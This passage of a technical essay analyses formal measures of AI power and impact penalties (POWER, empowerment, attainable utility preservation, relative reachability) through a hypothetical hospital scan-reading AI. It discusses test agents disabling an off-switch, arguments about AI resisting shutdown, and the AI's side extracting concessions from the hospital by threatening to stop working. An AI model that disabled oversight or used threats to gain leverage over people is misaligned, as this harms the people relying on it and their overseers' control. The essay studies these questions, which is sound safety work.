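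Such measures still need up-to-date figures for people's unaided ability. Oberman's model holds this ability fixed, which Oberman lists as a limitation because skills fade with disuse. A hospital that still credited its staff with 60 scans at stage 2 would calculate the AI's leverage as 40 points instead of the correct 60.

### How many states there are

POWER can also rise when leverage doesn't. Suppose the scan reader can display any of nine screensavers while idle, and each counts as a separate state. With the working state, there are ten states, and the largest of ten draws averages 10/11. POWER under the own-activity description therefore rises from 0.67 to 0.91, but nobody at the hospital would concede more to the AI than before.

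Thorstad uses a similar construction against the argument that most AI agents would resist shutdown. That argument depends on shutdown being a single state that the agent cannot leave. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of trivial states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If the theorems are a good guide to behaviour, designers therefore have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, counting them is not a good way to predict whether it would accept shutdown.

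Turner's essay *MDPs are not subjective* discusses a related objection. In the example, a student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Different histories then never lead to the same state, each state leads to the same number of new states, and POWER is equal everywhere. A complete record of past actions makes empowerment uninformative in the same way.

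Turner once agreed that POWER depends on subjective modelling choices, but he now thinks this is wrong. Developers decide what an agent observes and what actions it can take, and these decisions, together with how the world works, determine the states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost is not an enormous number of different final states, and this is a fact about how the agent encodes the game.

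This reply is good if the aim is to predict the agent's behaviour, and it rules out the nine screensavers unless the system distinguishes between them. It is less useful to the hospital. Suppose two suppliers sell equally accurate scan readers, one that encodes only its own activity and one that encodes only whether each scan was read. As the hospital loses its fallbacks, POWER stays at 0.667 for the first system and rises from 0.517 to 0.633 for the second, although the hospital would be equally exposed with either. Even if there is a fact about which description is right, it is a fact about the AI's inputs, which can differ between systems that the hospital needs equally.

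### A penalty for changing what is attainable

Attainable utility is also the basis of a method for making AI agents cautious. Designers often specify a goal imperfectly, and correcting it afterwards doesn't help if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as breaking expensive equipment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, reasoned that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many other goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them:

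$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent would get for goal $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty is rescaled, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, and subtracted from the agent's reward for its main task. Penalties based on relative reachability are a special case.

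The auxiliary goals can be random. In small grid worlds, as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. In 2020, Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a much larger game in which a careless agent destroys patterns of green cells. In one task, agents with the penalty caused 28% of the side effects that ordinary agents did. In a harder task, where cells appear at random, they caused 39% and earned 11% more reward than ordinary agents. In a third task, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects.

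The researchers suspect that one random goal can be enough because destroying something tends to make most goals harder at once. But the loss of a fallback makes one of the AI's possible goals easier and another harder, and leaves the rest unchanged. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the futures the method protects are the agent's own options.

The penalty also misses the hospital's losses for a simpler reason. Whatever happens regardless of the AI's action appears in both terms and cancels. Suppose the rival will close at the end of this week. For the goal "scan unread", with a discount factor of 0.8, this raises the value of the weeks from next week onwards from 0.4 to 1.6. The rival closes whether the AI reads or stays idle, so both $Q$-values include the extra 1.2, and subtraction removes it.

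The cancellation is deliberate. Turner and colleagues considered comparing the agent's present abilities with those it had at the start. That comparison would register all three of the hospital's losses, but it would also penalise an agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. They also considered comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. If the AI's success had driven the rival out of business, this comparison would count the closure. But under it, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal might save the vase, collect the reward and then dispose of it anyway, to return the world to how it would have been.

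They therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The AI's past contribution to a loss then doesn't count, because doing nothing for a week won't bring the rival back.

An action's measured effect can also nearly disappear if the AI could take the same action later. Suppose, contrary to the factoring condition, that a week of AI reading would close the rival for good. For the goal "scan unread", reading now is worth 1.6 and staying idle is worth 1.38. The difference is only 0.22 because the AI could still close the rival by reading next week. If this week were its only chance, staying idle would be worth 0.5 and the difference would be 1.1. Turner and colleagues found the same weakness with an agent that had two time steps in which to disable its off-switch. Disabling it on the first step incurred little penalty, because the agent could still have disabled it on the second.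 Their remedy is to compare what the agent could still achieve after several steps of doing nothing.

### When doing nothing means withdrawal

For the scan reader, doing nothing is staying idle. To calculate the penalty for reading, count each week's reward in the week the AI acts, leave out the rescaling, and let the AI have no influence over the fallbacks again. All later weeks then cancel, and each goal contributes the difference between this week's two actions:

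| Auxiliary goal | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be working | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Be idle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scan read | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Scan unread | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Penalty, first two goals** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Penalty, all four goals** | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The penalty for reading stays at 2 when the only goals are "work" and "idle", but it rises with each loss once the goals include the outcome. Even the ordinary goal "scan read" then adds to the penalty, because the penalty depends on how much difference the AI makes to the patient by acting rather than not acting. That difference grows as the fallbacks get worse.

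The penalty can therefore reflect dependence, but it applies to the wrong action. The AI incurs a growing penalty for reading scans and none for stopping, even at stage 3, when stopping would leave 80 scans in 100 unread. The method suits a robot that might break something, because the robot can usually do nothing without causing harm, but it is much less suited to a service that people rely on.

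Whether the AI would stop depends on its main task. The 2020 version of the method averages the penalty over the auxiliary goals, which gives 0.55, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at stages 0 to 3. Suppose the main task gives a reward of 1 for a week of reading and 0 for an idle week, and the average penalty is multiplied by $\lambda = 1.3$. The AI then reads at stages 0 and 1. It stops at stage 2, when the hospital's best fallback has dropped to 40 scans, because the penalty is now 1.04, more than the reward for reading.

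Suppose the main task gives a reward of 1 whenever anyone reads the scan properly. Reading then adds only $1-p$ to the reward from staying idle. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the AI would stay idle at stages 0 and 1 and read at stages 2 and 3. This pattern is much better, and it would leave the rival with some work.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as a common reference point in research on side effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, relate the main difficulties of penalizing side effects to basic design decisions.

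The choice matters more when the penalty adjusts automatically. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the $Q$-values with scores from overseers, which might be smaller AI models. They raise $\lambda$ after a harmful result and lower it after a safe one. When $\lambda$ is high enough, the agent always takes the baseline action, which they treat as a safe fallback. Their guarantee on the long-run rate of harm requires that enough caution eventually prevents harm.

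If harm included missed scans, a scan-reading AI whose baseline is to stay idle could not meet this requirement at stage 3. Suppose the hospital sets a target of 10% missed scans, and $\lambda$ has risen high enough to keep the AI idle. The fallback misses 80% of the scans, so $\lambda$ keeps rising and the AI stays idle.

Overman and Bayati suggest that the baseline could be either inaction or the action that does least harm by some known measure. For the AI that reads scans, the least harmful action would be to read them. The AI would then be penalized for staying idle, and the penalty would rise from 2.2 to 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6 as the hospital's fallbacks disappeared, giving the AI more reason to keep working. This would protect the hospital if the AI chose to withdraw, but not if the supplier cancelled the contract.

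## Why reachability does not change

Reachability is the attainable utility of a very simple goal: arriving in one particular state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and it is infinite if the agent never arrives. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. The agent's present state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never get to has 0. If $\gamma$ is 1, delay costs nothing, and reachability becomes the best chance of ever arriving:

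$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi P\left(N_\pi(x;y) < \infty\right)$$

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty for side effects. A simple one is the difficulty of getting back to some baseline state, but it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. They therefore proposed relative reachability, the average loss of reachability over all states $s$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$:

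$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ is the baseline. For example, a room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four possible states. An agent can reach all four while both vases are intact, two after it breaks one, and one after it breaks both. Without discounting, and with the untouched room as the baseline, the penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase and 0.75 for two.

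### Three baselines

The penalty depends heavily on the baseline. There are three common choices:

- The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since then.
- The stepwise-inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had behaved as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

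Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise version, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it.

The loss of staff skills shows how they differ. Let a state record whether the AI is working or idle and whether the staff still have their skill, so that there are again four states. After a permanent loss of skill the AI can reach only two of them. The undiscounted penalty depends on who caused the loss:

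| Cause of the loss | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten straight weeks of AI reading | 0.5 from then on | 0.5 from then on | 0.5 once, in the tenth week |
| The hospital ends its training | 0.5 from then on | 0 | 0 |

### Both activities stay within reach

The own-activity description has only two states, working and idle, and the AI can move between them in a week. Undiscounted reachability is therefore 1 for both at every stage. With a discount of 0.9, the state the AI is in has a reachability of 1 and the other has 0.9. Neither calculation includes the hospital's fallbacks.

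### An unread scan is certain eventually

Under the outcome description, an AI can get an unread scan by staying idle until the fallback misses one. The chance that the fallback reads every scan for $n$ weeks is $p^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. At stage 0 it drops below 10% after 22 weeks. The undiscounted reachability of "scan unread" is therefore 1 at every stage, and it would be lower only if the fallback never failed.

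Discounting brings in the waiting time. If the last scan was read, an idle AI reaches "scan unread" next week with probability $1-p$ and is otherwise back where it began:

$$R = 0.9\left[(1-p) + pR\right], \qquad R = \frac{0.9(1-p)}{1-0.9p}$$

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's leverage (points) | 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Average wait for an unread scan (weeks) | 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
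| Reachability of "scan unread", undiscounted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reachability of "scan unread", discount 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Leverage is 100 divided by the average wait. Discounted reachability rises with leverage, but most of the increase comes from the rival's exit, and the closure of the regional centre adds only 0.03. With a discount of 0.99, which Krakovna and colleagues used in their experiments, discounted reachability ranges only from 0.91 to 0.99. It misses the change that matters to the hospital, which is how many scans go unread every week, because reachability concerns the first unread scan.

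### Increases do not count

The penalty stays at zero even with discounted reachability. If the latest scan was read at both stage 0 and stage 3, "scan read" has a reachability of 1 at both stages. For "scan unread" the difference is $0.47 - 0.88$, and the formula replaces negative differences with 0. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That wouldn't help here, since any weight would be multiplied by zero.

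The penalty could count changes in both directions by taking the absolute difference. It would then be 0.15, 0.19 and 0.20 at stages 1 to 3, compared with stage 0. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as a separate design choice with drawbacks either way. Penalising increases can discourage an agent from making improvements that people want. Ignoring increases caused a problem in a test where the agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise have stopped it before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for decreases disabled the switch, while agents penalised for changes in both directions left it alone.

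Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call relative reachability and attainable utility "indexical" because both measure impact by what the agent itself can attain. A sufficiently powerful agent could change the world a great deal and still be able to reach most states, so a penalty for lost reachability would not restrain it much.

Under the full description, the decrease-only formula does produce a penalty, because the AI becomes less able to bring about "a fallback reads the scan" as the fallbacks disappear. If we treat each stage as permanent, the discounted reachability of that state falls from 0.89 at stage 0 to 0.64 at stage 3. Averaged over the three states, this gives a penalty of 0.08. The increased reachability of "nobody reads the scan", the outcome the hospital fears, still adds nothing to the penalty.

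### The same loss on both sides of the comparison

Suppose a designer avoids all of these problems by recording outcomes, discounting, and counting increases. If the designer uses an inaction baseline, the hospital's losses still cancel, as they do in attainable utility preservation, because they also happen in the imagined world where the AI stayed idle. At stage 3, if the AI's latest scan was read, the reachability of "scan unread" is 0.88. If a fallback read the scan in the imagined world, reachability there is also 0.88, so the difference is zero.

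In some weeks the fallback would have missed the scan, so the two worlds differ because the AI did its job by reading it. The resulting penalty for reading, averaged over all weeks, is about 0.03 at stage 0 and 0.09 at stage 3. Withdrawing again has no penalty.

The measured effect of an AI also depends on what counts as inaction. Lindner and colleagues point out that an earlier proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein compared the world with one in which nobody had ever deployed the agent, while later work mostly compares it with one in which the agent is present but does nothing. These can differ, since an agent's mere presence may influence its surroundings. For example, a hospital might stop training its staff to read scans because it has bought an AI, even if the AI sits idle. The staff would then lose skill with or without the AI acting, so the loss counts as an effect of the AI only if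 the comparison is with a hospital that never bought it and still trains its staff.

### A count that falls while leverage rises

Reachability can also move in the opposite direction from leverage. Let a state record the AI's own activity and which of the four stages the hospital has reached, which makes eight states. The stages follow a fixed timetable, say one year each, that the AI can't influence. Early in stage 0 the AI can reach all eight, simply by waiting for the later stages and choosing whether to work when they arrive. But it can never return to an earlier stage, so each loss removes two states for good:

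| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's leverage (points) | 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| States the AI can reach | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Undiscounted penalty, starting-state baseline | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Undiscounted penalty, inaction baselines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the count of states, the AI has lost three quarters of its reach by the time its leverage is eight times as large.

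The starting-state penalty rises with each loss, but it does not measure dependence. If the order were reversed, the hospital would begin with only its out-of-practice staff, and then the centre would open, the staff would regain their skill and a rival would arrive. The AI's leverage would fall from 80 points to 10, but the penalty would still be 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, because the AI still could not return to earlier stages. The penalty would also take these values if the stages were four calendar years at a hospital where nothing happened.

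Even as a record of losses, the penalty depends on the discount. With a weekly discount of 0.99, it is 0.25, 0.40 and 0.48 at the start of stages 1 to 3. With a weekly discount of 0.9, it is 0.24 at the start of all three, because states a year or more away were barely reachable from the start, so losing them adds little to the penalty.

### Why designers excuse changes from outside

A starting-state baseline would at least reflect the change in the hospital's situation, but Krakovna and colleagues rejected it because of how it makes agents behave. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Once someone has eaten the sushi, every state that contains it is out of reach, so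 an agent that has to keep those states reachable has a reason to take the sushi before the person can eat it.

On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is removing the sushi, agents with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a relative-reachability or attainable-utility penalty scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. The cruder penalty for being unable to return to the start caused no interference, but only because it was always at its maximum. The moving belt made a return impossible whatever the agent did.

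Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, isolated the effect of the baseline more directly. They rewarded agents for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Agents that computed the exact reward took the sushi in every episode without a baseline, and never took it with a baseline of doing nothing. Agents that approximated the reward with a neural network took the sushi at a rate of 0.64 per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it.

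The sushi problem also arises in the hospital example. Suppose a new supplier is about to enter the market and the AI can deter it. The supplier's arrival would make the starting state unreachable, so a starting-state penalty would give the AI a reason to keep it out. The same penalty would help the hospital by discouraging the AI from letting an existing rival close, but it doesn't distinguish between the two changes.

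The inaction baselines therefore miss the hospital's losses by design. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Krakovna explained that a baseline represents what happens by default, which may be bad. If someone dies while an agent is undeployed, she wrote in the comments, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This rule is sensible for assigning responsibility, but the hospital is equally exposed whoever caused the exposure.

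The rule is harder to apply when outside events are random. In their 2020 work, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. They want to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion, because comparing with an average over all occasions could make the agent interfere. Suppose the hospital's rival has a 5% chance of closing each week and has closed by week ten. In an averaged baseline, it is still open with a probability of about 0.6. If a state records the AI's activity and whether the rival is open, the AI would get an undiscounted penalty of about 0.29 for a closure it did not cause. Using the same random draw in both worlds reduces the penalty to zero, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do that outside a simulation.

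The stepwise inaction baseline can also fail to penalize harm that the agent causes. In an example from both of Krakovna's 2020 works, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and leaving it open leads to harm, such as the wind knocking over a vase. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default future, so the stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with inaction from the start. In the hospital example, this would penalize the AI for skills that its own work had eroded, as in the table of baselines, but it would still not penalize the AI for the rival's exit.

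### Measuring the hospital's reach instead

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that reachability and attainable-utility penalties take the agent's perspective. They start instead from the discounted probability that a person attains a goal, which they describe as a hybrid of the two measures. They calculate this probability for many possible goals, given the AI's expected behavior.

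That last condition matters a great deal for the hospital. For the goal "scan read", with a discount of 0.9 and the latest scan unread, the hospital's figure is 0.9 at every stage if we assume that the AI will keep working. If we assume that the AI has withdrawn, the figure falls from 0.89 to 0.84, 0.78 and then 0.64. So a measure of human capability can also stay constant through all three losses unless we calculate it for the case where the AI stops.

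*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a proposal by Kosoy that includes a comparison of that kind. The proposal concerns agents that can hand any decision to a human, and its baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. If the scan reader handed every scan to the hospital's best fallback, the baseline would be 90, 60, 40 and 20 scans. The AI's margin over that baseline would be 10, 40, 60 and 80 scans, the same numbers as its leverage in points. Like outcome empowerment, though, the margin would also grow if the AI became better at reading scans.

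## What happens when each side responds to the other

So far the AI could only read scans or stay idle, and the hospital could respond only by sending its scans elsewhere. One objection is that if the hospital would hand over patient records to keep the AI working, the AI's side can get them by asking. Getting the records is then an outcome the AI can bring about, so it belongs in the AI's option set. On this view, leverage is just another option, and the three measures didn't reflect it only because the model left out the action of asking.

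The objection accepts the assumptions of one-agent models, which include the hospital's behaviour in the AI's transition probabilities. If the hospital would refuse a demand at stage 0 but give in to it at stage 3, the correct probabilities differ between the two stages, and any measure calculated from them may differ too.

### A demand as an action

Suppose that each week the AI's side can either let the AI read without asking for anything or demand one of three concessions in return. The concessions would lose the hospital 30, 50 and 70 points. If the hospital refuses, the AI stays idle that week. Assume the hospital believes this threat and yields whenever it would lose more by refusing than by conceding.

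If the hospital refuses, it loses 10 points at stage 0, 40 at stage 1, 60 at stage 2 and 80 at stage 3. No demand succeeds at stage 0. The 30-point demand succeeds from stage 1, the 50-point demand from stage 2 and the 70-point demand at stage 3.

Let the AI sense only which concession it received, if any. Each action has one definite result, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. At stage 0 the only result is "no concession", and each loss adds another:

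| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's leverage (points) | 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Concessions the AI's side can obtain | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0 | 1 | 1.58 | 2 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Share of the four results within reach | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

All three measures now rise with every loss. If the AI also senses whether it worked that week, its empowerment is higher but follows the same pattern, at 1, 1.58, 2 and 2.32 bits.

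This example is convenient because the hospital would meet one more demand at each stage. If the only possible demand were for 5 points, empowerment would be 1 bit throughout, and if it were for 90, empowerment would be 0 throughout. But allowing a finer range of demands makes the objection stronger. Suppose the AI's side can demand any whole number of points from 1 to 100. The hospital would meet 9 of these demands at stage 0, then 39, 59 and 79. Counting "no concession" as a result too, the AI's side can bring about 10, 40, 60 and then 80 different results, matching its leverage at each stage. Empowerment is then the logarithm of leverage, and it rises by 3 bits as leverage grows eightfold.

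The earlier finding that the AI's measured power stays fixed therefore holds only if the AI cannot make demands, or if the hospital has decided its responses in advance and keeps to them as its fallbacks disappear. If the hospital weighs each demand against its fallbacks, the fallbacks affect what the AI's actions achieve, even though the AI still has no influence over them. Only the looser factoring condition then holds, but the example needed the strict one.

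The objection is correct, but a more powerful AI still need not be a more capable one. The scan reader has the same accuracy and speed in all four columns, and its supplier can send the same three demands, so only the hospital's answers differ. An engineer who tested only the AI at stage 0 and again at stage 3 would find no new ability, and would have to test the hospital to find the new options.

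### What the figures assume about the hospital

The rise in empowerment depends on a rule for when the hospital yields. Other rules give other figures for the same demands and the same fallbacks:

| Hospital's rule | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields if refusing would cost more | 0 | 1 | 1.58 | 2 |
| Still believes its staff can read 60 scans | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
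| Keeps to the rule that suited it at stage 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses every demand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteers the largest concession it would make | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hospital can always refuse, so the AI's side cannot guarantee itself any concession, and its guaranteed empowerment is 0 bits at every stage. A defender of the original result could cite this figure, which separates what the AI can do alone from what it can do only if someone gives in. But it is a poor forecast of what the hospital will do. At stage 3, a hospital that refused the 30-point demand would lose 80 points to save 30.

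The hospital's guarantee is more informative. The most the hospital can guarantee itself is its disagreement payoff, which falls with each loss, so a worst-case analysis has to include the hospital to detect the losses.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem with looking for leverage in the AI's option set. People may concede before anyone asks them to. A hospital manager who knows how much the hospital would lose in an idle week might offer better terms to avoid a dispute, or put off an inspection that would require switching the AI off. Suppose that at stage 3 the hospital hands over the 70-point concession at the start of every week. The AI's side receives it whatever the AI does, so the concession carries no information about the AI's actions. The hospital then has only 10 points left to lose by refusing a further demand, so none of the three demands would succeed. Empowerment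 is therefore 0 bits, as it was at stage 0, when the AI's side received nothing.

POWER is also 0.5 at both stages in this case, because the AI's side has only one possible result each time. Attainable utility for the goal of having the 70-point concession rises from 0 to 1, because it measures how well the agent can do at a goal, not whether the agent's choice caused the result. But an analyst would have to know which concession to look for to detect this rise.

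The figures also depend on how reliably the hospital yields. In stage 1, only the 30-point demand can succeed. Suppose the hospital meets it with probability $y$. The hospital concedes only if there is a demand, and even then not always, so this is another Z-channel. The formula for its capacity, with $1-y$ in place of $p$, gives 0.32 bits if the hospital yields half the time and 0.76 bits if it yields nine times in ten, though it loses the same 40 points by refusing in either case. Experiments on bargaining suggest that people respond less to their bargaining position than theory predicts, so an analyst could easily make an error of this size.

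A demand may also stop working after the AI makes it. Suppose the hospital responds to the first 50-point demand at stage 2 by retraining its staff, which takes ten weeks. Once the staff can read 60 scans again, the hospital loses only 40 points by refusing, so the demand fails. In a model where the hospital can answer each demand but never rebuild a fallback, the AI would keep this option permanently.

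Calculating the AI's leverage requires estimating how well the hospital's fallbacks perform. Finding the same leverage in the AI's option set also requires predicting what the hospital believes, how it will respond, and whether it will wait for a demand, so a measure based on the option set can be no better than those predictions.

### POWER when other players have strategies

Published extensions of POWER to several agents have to make the same choice about the other party. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner mentored, uses a Bayesian game. Each player first draws a type, which determines its reward function, and then all players choose their actions independently. A strategy specifies how a player acts for each type it might have, and a strategy profile $\sigma$ lists everyone's strategies. Player $i$'s POWER is the best reward it could expect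 against the others' strategies, averaged over its possible types:

$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(t_i, a_i, a_{-i})\right]\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is the player's type, $a_i$ its action and $r_i$ its reward. The other players' actions, $a_{-i}$, follow their strategies in $\sigma$.

Turner explains in the comments on Stavrianos's post that he first considered a worst-case version, in which everyone else works against the agent whatever its goal. The hospital that refuses every demand would be an example. Turner decided this version wasn't quite right. In a one-agent model, the agent's situation is the current state. In a game played once, he argues, it is the other players' strategies, so one should hold those fixed and ask how well the player could do.

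The main result is that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, the players' POWER adds up to at least that number. The two totals are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In a chess game between two beginners, for example, each player could win by playing perfectly against the other's mistakes, so both have the power to win even though only one of them can. As the players improve, these opportunities disappear and total POWER falls. Turner had expected the total to be constant for any strategies.

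Stavrianos generalizes this into "power-scarcity", the idea that one player tends to gain POWER at another's expense. The theorem doesn't apply to the hospital, because the total payoff there isn't constant, although the general idea seems to describe the case well. If the AI's side gains as much from concessions as the hospital loses, the two sides share 100 points whenever they agree. If the hospital refuses, they share only the value of its fallback. At stage 3 a refusal destroys 80 points, and this loss gives the AI its leverage. In a constant-sum game, no outcome can be worse for both sides than another, so neither side can threaten a mutual loss.

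The hospital can even violate the inequality. Suppose that at stage 3 the AI's side always demands 70 points and the hospital always refuses. The AI's side could get at most 0 against this hospital, and the hospital could get at most 30, by yielding. Their POWER adds up to 30, far below the 100 points they would share if they agreed.

A harder problem is deciding which strategies to hold fixed. Let the AI's side choose a demand, and let the hospital choose a rule for which demands it will meet. At stage 3 there are at least two Nash equilibria:

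- The AI's side demands 70 points and the hospital yields. The hospital keeps 30, which is more than its fallback of 20, and no other demand would get the AI's side more. The AI side's POWER is 70.
- The hospital's rule is to refuse everything, and the AI reads without asking for anything. The hospital keeps all 100 points, and the AI's side could not do better by making a demand, because the hospital would refuse it. The AI side's POWER is 0.

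So the AI's POWER at stage 3 can be anything from 0 to 70 with the same fallbacks and payoffs, depending on which strategies the analyst assumes. The analyst could discard the second equilibrium because the hospital would probably not keep to its rule when it faced a real demand, but that is a judgement about the hospital. A commenter on Stavrianos's post pointed out that this definition requires working out what the other players will do, which is itself a complex problem. The commenter also noted that linking the definition to Nash equilibria partly deals with this problem. That link helps little in the hospital's case, since both rules belong to an equilibrium.

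Turner also acknowledges a kind of power that the definition leaves out. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who convincingly threatens to tear off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Turner finds such commitments intriguing but outside the scope of the project, which is about competition for resources. They could matter a great deal in the hospital, where a law against sharing patient records would act as a commitment. A supplier that knew the hospital could not comply would gain nothing by demanding the records. Even with such a law, the hospital would still lose 80 points if the AI stopped reading.

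On his site, Turner has since prefaced Stavrianos's post with a warning that it treats reward functions as goals. He now thinks this misunderstands training, because rewards shape an AI system without necessarily becoming what it pursues. This objection limits what POWER can predict about a trained system's behaviour. It matters less for the hospital calculation, where the rewards only describe what each side would gain or lose from a deal.

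### Which policy comes first

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoid the choice between equilibria by fixing the human's policy before the AI's. A simulated human first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions, in an environment without an optimising AI. The researchers freeze these policies, and an AI agent then learns its best policy against each one. They calculate both agents' POWER with both sets of policies in place. The order reflects their assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that, from its perspective, they would seem to be standing still.

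The researchers placed the two agents in a maze with 31 open cells and gave them unrelated reward functions. Even so, positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. With far-sighted agents (a discount factor of 0.99), the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's was about −0.32. It fell to −0.45 when the researchers added a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell. The AI's POWER was then highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's POWER was low in those positions. The advantage of blocking appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above 0.9.

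In the maze, one agent's hold over another appears as an option, as the objection predicts. The AI can gain this option without moving if the human walks into the corridor. Something similar happens when the hospital loses a fallback.

But a demand, unlike a blocked corridor, works only if the human responds to it, and a human who learned without the AI would never have learned how to respond to one. If the hospital had likewise settled its policy before dealing with any AI supplier, the policy might not distinguish between a week with a demand and a week without one. The AI's side would then get the same result whatever it asked for, so the demand channel would carry 0 bits at every stage. If the AI's side instead states its terms before the hospital decides, the channel carries 0, 1, 1.58 and 2 bits at successive stages.

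Fixing the human's behaviour before the AI responds is a reasonable way to study an AI that can outmanoeuvre people. It is less suitable for contract negotiations, where the hospital has time to read the supplier's terms, look at its alternatives and decide. The assumption can also overstate how long an AI would keep an advantage, because it leaves the human unable to retrain staff or look for another supplier.

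### The hospital's power with and without the AI

Another way to avoid predicting the hospital's concessions is to measure what the hospital can do. Heitzig and Potham take a person's capability for each possible goal, which is the discounted probability of attaining it, and combine these capabilities into one figure, individual power, measured in bits:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

$C_g$ is the capability for goal $g$. The exponent $\zeta$ has to be greater than 1 so that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes counts as more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. A person who can attain any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power.

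One reason for the suggested exponent of $\zeta = 2$ is symmetry. If $k$ outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, individual power is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. With $\zeta = 2$ this is $-\log_2 k$, which is as far below zero as the value for complete control, $\log_2 k$, is above it.

The hospital example covers a single scan over one week without discounting, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow when they extend the measure to fixed periods. The hospital's capability for "scan read" is then 1 at every stage if the AI keeps serving, and $p$ if it withdraws.

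The loss can also show up while the AI keeps serving, if the analyst adds a second goal, "scan read without the AI". The hospital attains the first goal with certainty by using the AI, and the second with probability $p$ by using its best fallback. With an exponent of 2, its individual power is

$$I = \log_2(1 + p^2)$$

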